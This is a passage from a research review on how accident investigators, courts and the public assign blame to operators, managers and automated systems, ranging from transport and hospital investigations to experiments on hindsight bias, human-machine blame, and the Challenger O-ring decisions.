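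The paper attributes the difference mainly to the kinds of accidents the two boards investigate. The Canadian reports include many private pilots and owner-operated small charter vessels and fishing boats, often in remote places. An owner alone on a boat has no manager to share the blame. The Canadian board also publishes minor and major cases in one series, while the NTSB keeps its lesser accidents in separate briefs, which the count left out. The paper also mentions differences in investigator training and methods of analysis as a possible explanation.

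If small accidents really have fewer organizational causes, the Canadian reports are fair to the people in them. But if investigators dig less when an accident is small, operators in small accidents are treated less fairly than the NTSB's major reports suggest, and small accidents are far more common than major ones. The counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, partly because an analyst can often classify the same fact as either human error or an organizational cause. Johnson and Holloway cite a study of 66 accidents by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, in which a third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night. One analyst might classify that as human error, and another might classify it as an organizational problem because the owner had put nobody else on watch.

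Railways make a better comparison, because every train driver's work involves a company, a track owner and a regulator. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, examined all 35 ordinary railway reports that the independent boards of three Scandinavian countries issued in 2008 and 2009. They placed 68 to 78% of the causes at the level of staff, equipment and physical processes. Companies and their managers accounted for 19 to 27%, and regulators, governments and dealings between organizations for 3 to 5%.

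The Scandinavian figures count a broken wheel at the same level as a driver's mistake, so they do not show that the boards blamed drivers. But even added together, individuals and equipment come to only 47 to 53% in the NTSB's railway reports. Part of the gap may come from the counting method. Cedergren and Petersen counted every sentence that described a cause in the analysis section of a report, 1,576 in all, while Holloway and Johnson used only the formal statement of cause. Investigators who spend 20 pages on brakes and signals and one paragraph on management may still give management a full line in that statement. The NTSB reports also dealt only with major accidents. The Scandinavian count does show that independence alone is not enough to turn investigators' attention towards management.

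Dien, Dechy and Guillaume (2012), in *Accident investigation*, go further and claim that transport boards, including the NTSB, still concentrate on technical failures and the actions of frontline operators. They give no count to support this. Holloway and Johnson's figures contradict the claim for the NTSB's major reports, though it fits the Scandinavian railways fairly well.

The causes named in official reports have also changed over time. In Johnson and Holloway's preliminary results from NTSB reports, operators' errors made up a smaller share of causes in 1996–2004 than in 1976–1984, while the share of organizational causes rose. There were signs that the share of human error had risen again by 2004–2006. Perrow's complaint about the NTSB may have been more accurate when he made it in the early 1980s. Organizational factors also became more prominent in Canadian shipping reports between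 1996 and 2004. Johnson and Holloway suggest that this may reflect Reason's influence on how the Canadian board trained its investigators, which would mean that a theory of accidents had changed the causes that investigators found.

### Chemical plants

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates explosions and fires at refineries and chemical works. In *Investigating Beyond the Human Machinery*, two CSB staff members, Mackenzie and Holmstrom (2008), review five of the board's cases in which someone at the plant seemed to have made a mistake. They conclude in each case that the workers were neither careless nor the cause of the accident.

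The hardest case for Mackenzie and Holmstrom is the 2004 explosion at the Formosa Plastics works in Illinois. While cleaning a reactor, an operator went downstairs to drain the wash water and walked to the wrong reactor, which was full of flammable vinyl chloride. A safety interlock kept the drain valve shut, but the operator bypassed it without telling anyone. The explosion killed five workers, including the operator. Mackenzie and Holmstrom argue that the company had relied on training and procedures when it could have fitted an interlock that nobody could bypass without a manager's authority. Two earlier incidents, one at the same site, had already revealed the danger.

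At BP's Texas City refinery, where 15 people died in 2005, operators had overfilled a distillation tower while starting it up. The CSB found that operators had filled the tower beyond the range of its level gauge in 15 of 19 start-ups. They did this to protect the furnace from damage, and managers had never looked into it. The operators had also worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

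This is good evidence that a thorough investigator can find an organizational cause behind a glaring mistake. It doesn't show how often investigators do so, because Mackenzie and Holmstrom picked the cases to make the point. They also start from the principle that human error is a symptom and never a cause. By that principle, no operator's error at any plant would count as a cause, although bypassing the interlock plainly was one under the definition in Annex 13. Dien and colleagues add that the CSB had carried out dozens of investigations before it produced a thorough organizational analysis, at Texas City. The closest thing to a count for this kind of industry is Holloway and Johnson's small set of pipeline and hazardous-materials reports, in which organizations accounted for about 70% of the causes and the NTSB never named an individual without also naming an organization.

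### Hospitals that investigate themselves

The NTSB and the CSB are independent of the companies they investigate, but most employers investigate their own accidents. Hospitals' internal investigations are by far the best documented. They usually take the form of a root cause analysis, in which a small team from the hospital reconstructs what happened to a patient, lists the contributing factors and recommends changes.

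Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, analysed 300 investigations into the most serious category of harm, from 56 Australian health services in 2022 and 2023. People accounted for 47% of the contributing factors, more than any other level of the system. That share is close to the Canadian figures and well above the American ones, but the category includes communication within the care team and the patient's own medical condition as well as staff error. The hospital named no contributing factor in 23% of the investigations.

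Bowditch and colleagues graded about 1,300 recommendations on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, on which a remedy is weaker the more it relies on people behaving differently. Training, education and sharing the lessons with a department are weak remedies. A new policy or a standard form for handovers is medium. A strong remedy changes the equipment or the building so that the mistake becomes difficult to make. They graded 43% of the recommendations as weak and 51% as medium, leaving about 6% as strong.

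Other reviews also found that strong remedies are rare. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) pooled 4,579 recommendations from ten studies of hospitals' own investigations and classed fewer than 7% as strong. Only 17 recommendations called for more staff or less work, and only 16 for a device that physically prevents the error. Estimates of the share of weak remedies vary much more. An earlier review that Lea and colleagues cite put it at 80%, nearly twice the Australian figure, although it used a different scale. The estimate depends a good deal on whether a rewritten policy counts as a real change. Reason suspected that organizations write new procedures partly to calm themselves, so he might have classed some of the medium remedies as weak.

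*Our first review*, an evaluation of root cause analyses in Hong Kong's public hospitals, describes how investigation teams arrived at weak remedies. When a team traced an incident to staff behaviour, it generally recommended discussing the incident at a department meeting or re-educating the people involved. In one case, a patient received the wrong dose of an antibiotic after a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist misunderstood one another. The team blamed unclear communication without explaining what had been unclear, and recommended telling other staff about the incident.

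Managers may be part of the problem. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* covers errors at Kuopio University Hospital in Finland from 2017 to 2021. Managers left the space for improvements blank or wrote that none was necessary in 49% of the reports, compared with about 21% for the staff who reported the errors. The staff's proposals were also stronger on average. Both groups were commenting on the same errors, so even if many were too small to need a remedy, that would not explain the difference.

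Retraining a nurse treats the nurse's knowledge or attention as the problem, though it is not punishment and does not necessarily make the nurse a scapegoat. Independent boards sometimes take the same approach. *Learning from accident investigations*, a related comparison of three countries' investigation boards, found that about half of the recommendations concerned human factors.

### Where investigators stop

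An investigator can always trace a cause one step further back, such as from a tired driver to the roster. Cedergren and Petersen summarise three practical stop rules that the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in 1990. Investigators stop when they run out of information, when they reach a familiar kind of failure that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they reach something they know how to fix.

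Under all three rules, investigators tend to stop at the operator. The data recorder shows exactly when a driver braked, but no instrument records why a manager approved a roster. Everybody has lost concentration at some time, so a lapse seems to need no further explanation. And a company can retrain a driver within a week. Time also limits how far investigators can look. In the four hospital studies for which Lea and colleagues had figures, investigators spent between three and 90 hours on a case, and three hours is hardly enough to interview everybody on the ward, let alone the people who set its budget.

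Interviews with investigators support the rule about cures. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 investigators from several industries in Sweden for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010). They found that many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", meaning those with a remedy that was practical at the time. They attributed this more to investigators' working conditions than to flawed thinking, and those conditions resembled the ones investigators find behind accidents.

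What counts as practical depends on the investigator's position in the organization. Dien and colleagues argue that analysts tend to stop at causes their own level of the organization can address. An analyst at a plant can recommend a clearer procedure there, but has little hope of changing a decision made at head office and so may leave it out. This would explain why hospitals' own teams so rarely ask for more staff. Some analysts surely do protect their superiors, but the pattern can arise without that motive.

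Investigators' expectations also influence what they find, which the psychologist Erik Hollnagel called "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". An investigator who thinks of accidents as chains of errors will find errors, while one who has read Reason will find latent conditions. If formal methods shape these expectations, boards with different methods should reach different results. Cedergren and Petersen compared three Scandinavian boards and found that all three divided their attention among staff, managers and regulators in much the same way, even though two used a formal method consistently and the third had none in particular.

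Cedergren and Petersen thought the investigators' backgrounds mattered more. They interviewed two people from each board and learned that most of the railway investigators had been train drivers, maintenance staff or traffic controllers, and tended to concentrate on what they knew. No board had more than four railway investigators. If this is right, a better manual will do little, and a board that wants to understand managers should hire someone who has studied management or worked as a manager. Dien and colleagues report a 2001 European survey of 49 companies, authorities and research centres, in which only nine treated expertise in human behaviour as a reason to choose an investigator.

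*The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators in health care, transport, nuclear power and the rescue services, found that most felt no pressure to take their work in a particular direction. They did report scarce resources, and they spent comparatively little time on remedies. People are not always aware of pressure, and few would readily admit giving way to it. But even if every investigator were honest, the stop rules would produce many of the same reports.

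Investigators with different purposes can also stop tracing the causes of the same accident at different points. After a gas plant exploded at Longford in Australia, the company that owned it and the courts identified different causes, and the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who studied the case independently, identified a third set. Dien and colleagues suggest making use of such differences by having several teams investigate a major accident in parallel and then compare their findings. They admit that this would take a lot of time and money, so it could hardly help a nurse or driver whose accident gets no news coverage.

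## Experiments on how people assign blame after accidents

A driver named first in an official report may really have been the main cause of the accident, and real accidents differ too much for a comparison of reports to show whether the investigators were fair. In an experiment, researchers can give people accounts of the same accident that differ in only one detail, such as whether anybody died. If people's judgements of the driver also differ, that detail must be the reason. Most of these experiments use vignettes, short written cases that participants read before answering questions.

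### Judging with the ending known

Anyone investigating a collision knows the outcome, which the driver did not know beforehand. In *Hindsight bias*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff says he began studying this problem partly because of a book on Pearl Harbor. The book described how hindsight led people to blame Kimmel, the navy commander, for missing signals that had been hard to tell from noise before the attack.

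For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave several hundred students in Israel a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the account. Others also read how the event had ended, but Fischhoff varied the ending between groups, so most of these students believed something false. All the students then estimated how likely each of four endings had been. Students who had not read an ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who thought the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, the reported ending seemed more likely to students who believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

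The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. One sentence in the account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.8, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. After a crash, a driver's passing remark about feeling tired could similarly look like an obvious warning. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending, they still overestimated what they would have known without it.

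Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists two attempts that failed, one from 2025, and one from 2021 that succeeded with 890 participants. Researchers have also found hindsight bias in many other settings over the past 50 years, and warning people about it does little to reduce it.

Fischhoff measured how likely an event seemed, not how much people blamed those involved. Hindsight could lead to blame if an investigator who thinks a crash was foreseeable concludes that the driver should have foreseen it. People may also show what psychologists call outcome bias, judging a decision by its result even when they know exactly what the odds were.

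Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether the outcome of a decision affects how people rate it, even when they know the odds. Twenty students rated decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across seven pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.70.

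The students saw both versions of each case, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication with 692 people who each saw only one version, found a considerably larger effect. It appeared even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

The severity of an injury also affects how experts judge the care that preceded it. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers did not know the purpose of the study. The share of ratings judging the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when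 the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when the change was reversed. The task is close to what an expert witness or a hospital reviewer does, so this is the most worrying of these results for real investigations.

Outcome bias may be weaker when the care was plainly good. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care*, 191 doctors, most of them emergency physicians, rated the care lower after a bad outcome in three of four cases. The exception was a headache case in which the researchers had described excellent care. There is also some evidence that senior doctors show less outcome bias than junior ones, either because they have learned more or because they are less willing to change their minds.

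Caplan's reviewers judged doctors whose control, knowledge and conduct were the same in both versions, so the extra criticism after a permanent injury had no basis in what the doctors did. This is harder to say about real accidents because, as Baron and Hershey point out, a bad result is reasonable evidence of a bad decision when we don't know what the person knew at the time. They also accept that it can make sense to punish people more when the consequences are worse. A longer sentence for a driver whose passenger died may be defensible, but it is a mistake for a reviewer to rate the driving itself as worse because of the death.

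Neither bias explains why people would blame an operator rather than a manager. A fatal crash can make a manager's badly planned roster look as foolish as a driver's late braking. Hindsight would lead an investigator to single out the driver only if something else had already drawn the investigator's attention to the driver.

### Self-protection

People may also assign blame to feel safer, which psychologists call defensive attribution. If somebody could have avoided an accident, the rest of us can hope to avoid one like it, so we look hard for something the person did wrong. In a 1966 experiment that Baron and Hershey describe, the psychologist Walster found that people held a driver more responsible for an accident when it did more damage. Walster's explanation was that people want to believe events are controllable.

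Supervisors and workers have different interests to protect, so we should expect them to explain the same accident differently even if both are honest. If they do, an investigator who interviews only supervisors will get a one-sided account.

Even people who do the same job may judge a colleague's mistake by its result. In a 1981 experiment by Mitchell and Kalb, which Baron and Hershey also describe, nurses judged other nurses who had made mistakes, such as leaving a bed rail down. They held a colleague more responsible if the patient then fell out of bed than if nothing happened, although they could all imagine making that mistake themselves.

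### How the report tells the story

In *Accident Report Interpretation*, Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) gave each of 93 construction company employees one of three reports on the same real accident and asked for three corrective actions. The employees included engineers, construction managers and safety advisers, the sort of people who decide what to change after an accident.

One report was the company's original, which told a single story centred on human error. Another described strengths and weaknesses in areas such as equipment, staffing and the working environment. The third gave each person's account word for word, including contradictions, and listed the constraints they had worked under.

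Readers of the original report aimed 28% of their proposed actions at the people involved, for instance by suggesting retraining. The share was 8% among readers of the report on strengths and weaknesses and 5% among readers of the one with several accounts. Only readers of the original proposed punishing anyone, in four of their 99 suggestions.

The two alternative reports also contained background facts that the original left out, so readers may have responded to those facts rather than the style. Heraghty and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that the style of a report determines which facts its author includes. This is plausible, since someone writing a simple story of error has little reason to include a paragraph about the schedule. But a company might still get the same benefit by adding that paragraph to its usual report.

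Even among readers of the original, more than 70% of the suggestions concerned the workplace or its procedures. The experiment also measured which remedies readers suggested rather than whom they blamed, and someone who recommends retraining a worker may not think the worker did anything wrong. Still, the results suggest that hospitals may recommend retraining so often partly because the people who choose the remedy have read accounts that describe little else to fix.

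### When a person and a machine both fail

Elish based the idea of the moral crumple zone on famous accidents, in which nobody could vary who was at the controls. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) varied this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, using an imaginary car with two drivers. The primary driver steers, and the secondary driver watches and steps in if the primary driver makes a mistake. Either can be a human or a machine.

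In some stories, only the secondary driver made a mistake, swerving a safely driven car into a pedestrian. Participants blamed that driver far more than the other, whether it was a human or a machine. In the first study, the mistake raised a driver's rating by about 64 points on a 100-point scale, and whether the driver was human made no reliable difference.

In other stories, the primary driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing. Both had failed, and participants now gave the human a higher rating than the machine. The gap varied widely between the five studies.

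| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short story, one pedestrian | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short story, one pedestrian | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Imitation newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Imitation newspaper article | 2.6 |

The last study used a nationally representative sample of Americans. Both drivers scored in the high 60s for blame, and the 2.6-point gap between them was statistically reliable but so small that most people would hardly notice it. The gap was four times as large in the fourth study, whose participants saw the same kind of article, so the type of participant may matter a good deal. In the national sample, most but not all demographic groups blamed the human more. The general public therefore probably blames the human slightly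 more when both drivers have failed, at least in stories this simple.

Participants blamed the machine less when it shared control with a human. In the first study, the machine got 68 blame points when machines filled both roles, but 57 when it steered in exactly the same way with a human as the secondary driver. In the second study, the machine got 76 points when it was the only driver of a fully automated car, 60 when a human watched over it, and 49 when it watched over a human. Awad and colleagues attribute the gap between human and machine blame to this reduction in the machine's blame, not to any extra blame for the human.

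These figures are good evidence that people blame the machine too little when a human is present. They are weaker evidence that people blame the human too much, because a driver who failed to brake for a pedestrian arguably deserves a high blame score.

Whether a driver was steering or only monitoring also made little difference. Secondary drivers scored about seven points lower than primary drivers in the second study, but the scores were within two points of each other in the other four studies. If people blamed drivers less for having less control, we might expect them to assign less blame to someone who was only monitoring.

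### Crashes that the driver could hardly prevent

The drivers in those stories could have avoided the pedestrian. Drivers of real partly automated cars are often less able to avoid a crash, because monitoring for a long time dulls their attention and an emergency may leave no time to recover it. Researchers in the Netherlands asked 238 people with driving licences about a crash in which a car had driven itself for a long time and then suddenly required its driver to take over. In different versions, the driver was paying attention or had been distracted for seconds or minutes, either by the car's entertainment system or by a wandering mind.

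Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower out of 100 than an attentive driver's, and they thought a less aware driver was less able to take control. These judgments had no detectable effect on how responsible they held the driver, and distraction itself raised the driver's responsibility rating by about 10 points. Participants rated the car and its manufacturer more than 50 points less responsible than the driver, and did not hold them more responsible when the driver was less able to act.

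A driver who had chosen to use the entertainment system also got no more blame than one whose mind had wandered. A fair judgement of an operator should take control and conduct into account, but here neither affected blame in the expected way. Participants may have had a reason for this, since many argued that the driver had chosen to use such a car, knew it needed supervision and had failed to supervise it. On that view, the driver's mistake was letting their attention drift earlier, and being unable to act at the last moment does not excuse it.

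That argument is much stronger for someone who looks at a screen than for someone whose mind wanders after an hour of watching a car drive well. The researchers did not tell participants how common such mind-wandering is, and most had rarely or never driven such a car. Other experiments have found that people do shift responsibility to the car or its maker when the occupant has no steering wheel, pedals or other means of taking over. The public seems to care much more about whether a person had the formal power to intervene than whether they could realistically have used it.

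### Receiving control from a machine

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (2022), the lawyer and psychologist Joseph Avery had 30 people who could sit on an American jury read 16 reports of accidents in which a car's AI had told the driver to take over. They rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average rating was 12.5, and no report averaged above 28. Avery then repeated the test with new groups of 30 people, replacing the AI on the scale first with its developers and then with the company that made it. The averages were 12.5 with the developers and 15.4 with the company.

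Another 35 people answered 14 questions about a single accident, including who had caused it, who deserved the blame and who should be legally liable. They gave much the same answer to all of these. The law distinguishes causing an accident from being liable for it, but jurors may not separate the two unless someone explains how.

The driving results are weaker evidence than they look. In some of the reports, the driver had been in control for half an hour or more when the accident happened, so it is reasonable to blame that driver. A single scale also forces people to take fault away from one party to give it to the other. There was no comparison with a human who hands over the wheel, so the scores might reflect a general tendency to blame whoever was driving last.

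Avery addressed that last problem in a different setting. The 130 participants read about a court that used an expert adviser to recommend bail. Half read that the adviser was an AI and half that it was a human. Judges had to review each case and make the final decision, but they rarely departed from the advice. The adviser recommended $40,000 for a young Black man when $5,000 would have been more usual. The judge agreed, and the man spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. Researchers later suspected racial bias.

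On a similar scale, where 0 put all the blame on the judge, the average was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a human. The second figure is not reliably different from an even split. The judge acted the same way in both versions, so the difference of about nine points comes from the adviser being a machine. This is Avery's best evidence, but the effect is far smaller than in the driving study.

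Avery's explanation is that people look for someone capable of doing wrong. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100, the human adviser's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and they tended to assign more fault to those they rated higher. But an AI's developers are human too, and naming them in the driving study did not reduce the blame on the driver. Avery suggests that developers seem too remote and too numerous to be blamed in the AI's place, which is possible but needs separate testing.

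In another study, 80 people read the bail case with the AI adviser, and half of them also read that research shows handoffs put the recipient at a disadvantage. The average was 38.3 without this information and 49.4 with it, which is almost an even split. The information said explicitly that handoffs set people up to fail, so it was closer to a defence lawyer's argument than to a judge's neutral instruction. Answers also varied more in the group that read it, and Avery suspects that some people blamed the judge more after learning that recipients perform badly. Even so, the result is a good reason for a defence team to call an expert on human performance.

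### Machines that drive alone

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that, on average, people blamed a machine driver more than a human driver who made the same mistake. It compared a car driven only by a human with a car driven only by a machine. In the first study, 198 people each read six stories of a driver's mistake that led to a crash, and in the second, 317 people each read five. Each person judged only one type of driver. The difference in blame was fairly small, and in the second study it was inconclusive for simple situations. The paper's text and captions give different statistics for the comparison, though all are significant.

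The difficulty of the situation mattered much more. In the second study, drivers averaged about 73 points out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. People can make allowances for a driver in a hard position, but they may not recognize a sudden handover or an hour of uneventful monitoring as one.

Franklin and colleagues found that participants thought the machine was more likely to make a mistake, so higher expectations of its driving do not explain why they blamed it more.

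These findings seem to contradict those of Awad and Avery, but the experiments tested different situations. Franklin's participants never had to divide blame between a human and a machine, because only one driver was present. Awad and colleagues' participants also blamed a machine heavily when it drove alone, and blamed it less only when a human shared control. Together, the results suggest that a machine gets a good deal of blame when it is alone and less when a person nearby could have stepped in. If so, a company that puts an overseer beside its machine may reduce the machine's share of the blame even if the overseer can do little to prevent an accident.

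### Doctors who follow or overrule an AI

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examined how people judge overseers who accept bad advice and those who reject good advice. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. A hospital AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 American adults acting as jurors, 1,358 German adults, and 248 German doctors acting as medical experts, whom German courts appoint and usually rely on.

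| Dose the doctor gave | The AI's advice | American adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Non-standard, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The first two rows cover one treatment, and the last two cover the other. In all three groups, participants rated the doctor as more reasonable when the AI had recommended the treatment the doctor gave. Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised the rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. In the German samples, not all the differences were reliable, and German adults rated the two doctors who gave the non-standard dose almost the same.

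Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following an AI when it departs from standard care. These results suggest that a doctor who does so risks little blame from the people who would judge the case. However, overruling an AI may look worse to them than agreeing with it. A doctor who wants to avoid blame may then approve advice that should be questioned, which defeats the purpose of having a doctor check it.

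That risk should not be exaggerated. All the averages were above the middle of the scale, so participants generally found each decision reasonable even though the patient was harmed. The researchers collected the answers in 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to medical AI may have changed since. They also excluded nearly half of the American participants for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks.

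German doctors were more lenient than the German public in every version. Defensive attribution would predict this, since any doctor might face such a claim one day. Doctors may also know better than the public how much treatment varies between competent colleagues.

Tacconelli and colleagues did not ask how much blame the AI, its maker or the hospital deserved. The bail experiment did ask about the AI, and participants assigned more fault to the judge who followed its advice than to the AI. The two results are compatible because people can see following an AI as more reasonable than overruling it and still blame the person who followed it more than the AI.

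### From questionnaires to real decisions

Participants in these experiments read for a few minutes and had nothing at stake. Investigators may spend months on an accident, interview the people involved and argue over drafts with colleagues. The extra time and discussion may correct a first impression or help them build a better case for it. The anaesthetists in Caplan's study come closest to real investigators, but they too worked alone from written cases, and nobody asked them to look for causes beyond the care itself.

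Employers differ from these participants mainly in their motives. Cook and Nemeth argue that hospitals dismiss nurses to limit the hospital's own liability, a motive that surveys of uninvolved adults can't detect. The experiments do show that people can blame an operator without having any self-interest in doing so. Avery makes this point against Elish's account of the crumple zone, arguing that members of the public have no reason to protect a bail algorithm's reputation but still tend to blame the judge.

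Courts add evidence, lawyers, instructions on the law and, in a jury trial, discussion among the jurors. Franklin and colleagues think discussion and press coverage would enlarge a small difference, because people tend to adopt the majority view around them. Avery's experiment with the extra information suggests that a good defence lawyer might shrink it instead. We also can't infer from a rating of 70 out of 100 whether a jury would convict, or what sentence would follow.

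Awad and colleagues expect jurors to favour manufacturers when a driver has also made a mistake, although the gap of 2.6 points in their own national sample is weak support for this. They want national safety rules for such cars, and do not think the threat of lawsuits will push companies hard enough. They cite as a precedent the period before the 1960s, when drivers were blamed for crashes and car makers had little reason to protect the people inside. Their argument for rules does not depend entirely on their prediction about jurors. If jurors split the blame evenly when the design was mostly at fault, a manufacturer would still have too little incentive to improve the car.

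Another limitation is the choice of answers. Participants could usually blame the driver, the machine or its manufacturer, but they could not blame an employer who had scheduled long monitoring shifts or a regulator who had approved the system. We can therefore learn a fair amount from the experiments about how people divide blame between an operator and a machine, but very little about how they would divide it between an operator and a manager.

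### The responsibility that overseers accept

Overseers may also judge themselves differently from how outsiders judge them. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people watch videos from an autonomous delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always listed six actions, but for some participants an AI had blocked two, four or five of them as unsafe. In the last situation every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. The participants then rated how responsible they felt.

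Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt they had done less to cause it. But participants with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six, so a small amount of choice was enough to increase their sense of responsibility. All participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

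People with only one available action did not shift responsibility to the developer, whom they rated about as responsible as the other groups did, so part of the responsibility seems to have gone to nobody. This creates an awkward choice for a company, because the design that worked best was also the one in which the human contributed least. Participants with one action made better and faster decisions than the rest because the AI had removed the wrong answers, while cutting the list from six actions to two brought no reliable improvement.

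Faas and colleagues warn that designers could be tempted to offer a pretend choice, such as one between a sensible action and a useless one, so that overseers keep feeling responsible. They argue that holding a person responsible on that basis would be unreasonable. Their participants rated only themselves, the AI and its developer, and no outsider judged them. An overseer who had only one option may feel blameless, but outsiders may still blame them. Avery's participants put more of the fault on a judge than on an AI, even though judges in that court almost always followed the AI's advice.

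## The Challenger and Columbia inquiries

The people in those experiments could seldom blame anyone above the operator, but official investigators can, and they did so at length after two American space shuttle disasters. Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people on board. The astronauts were the operators nearest to the failure, but they had no warning they could have acted on, so investigators looked for causes among the managers and engineers on the ground.

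### The seals in Challenger's boosters

Two solid-fuel rocket boosters helped lift the shuttle off the ground. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built each booster from steel segments stacked end to end. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments against the burning gas inside. On 28 January 1986 a joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, traced the fault to the 1970s.

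Thiokol had expected the pressure at ignition to close the joint more tightly on the rings. In a 1977 test the joint opened instead, by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause serious problems. Engineers disagreed at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos, which a branch chief signed. The first warned of gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

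Hot gas first burned a ring in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. Nobody reported the damage at the top-level review before the third mission. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the vehicle, but the shuttle kept flying. When rings came back damaged, engineers worked out how much erosion a ring could undergo and still seal, and managers accepted anything below that limit. At one stage engineers expected erosion of up to 0.090 inches and had shown that a ring could survive 0.095.

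In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at an estimated 53°F (12°C), and more soot got past the first ring than on any earlier flight, all of which had been warmer. That July, after gas had eroded a backup ring in another booster joint, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the problem was resolved. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

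Thiokol set up a task force to redesign the seals, but its members struggled to get help from the rest of the company. One of them, Robert Ebeling, began a report in October 1985 with the word "HELP!" Two months later, Thiokol asked NASA to close its file on O-ring erosion. When the Commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why he had recommended this while the work was unfinished, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall had wanted to close its older problems. Its clerks then recorded the erosion problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake, and it was not discussed in the readiness review for Challenger's last flight.

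### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, forecasters expected 22°F (−6°C) overnight and about 26°F at launch time. Ebeling called a meeting of Thiokol engineers, including Roger Boisjoly, another member of the task force. They were alarmed, and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, asked Marshall for a teleconference.

The Rogers Commission reconstructed the rest of the night from testimony. On a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until at least noon the next day. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, took this as a recommendation and urged his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston. Reinartz did not take it as a recommendation and decided not to tell Aldrich.

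The main call began at 8:45 p.m. with 34 people at three sites. Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would be slow to seal the joint, and compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Someone objected that a flight at 75°F had also let soot past a ring. When others asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he could not. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, for his view, and Kilminster also declined to recommend a launch.

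Marshall's managers attacked the reasoning. George Hardy, the center's deputy head of engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under it the shuttle might not fly until April.

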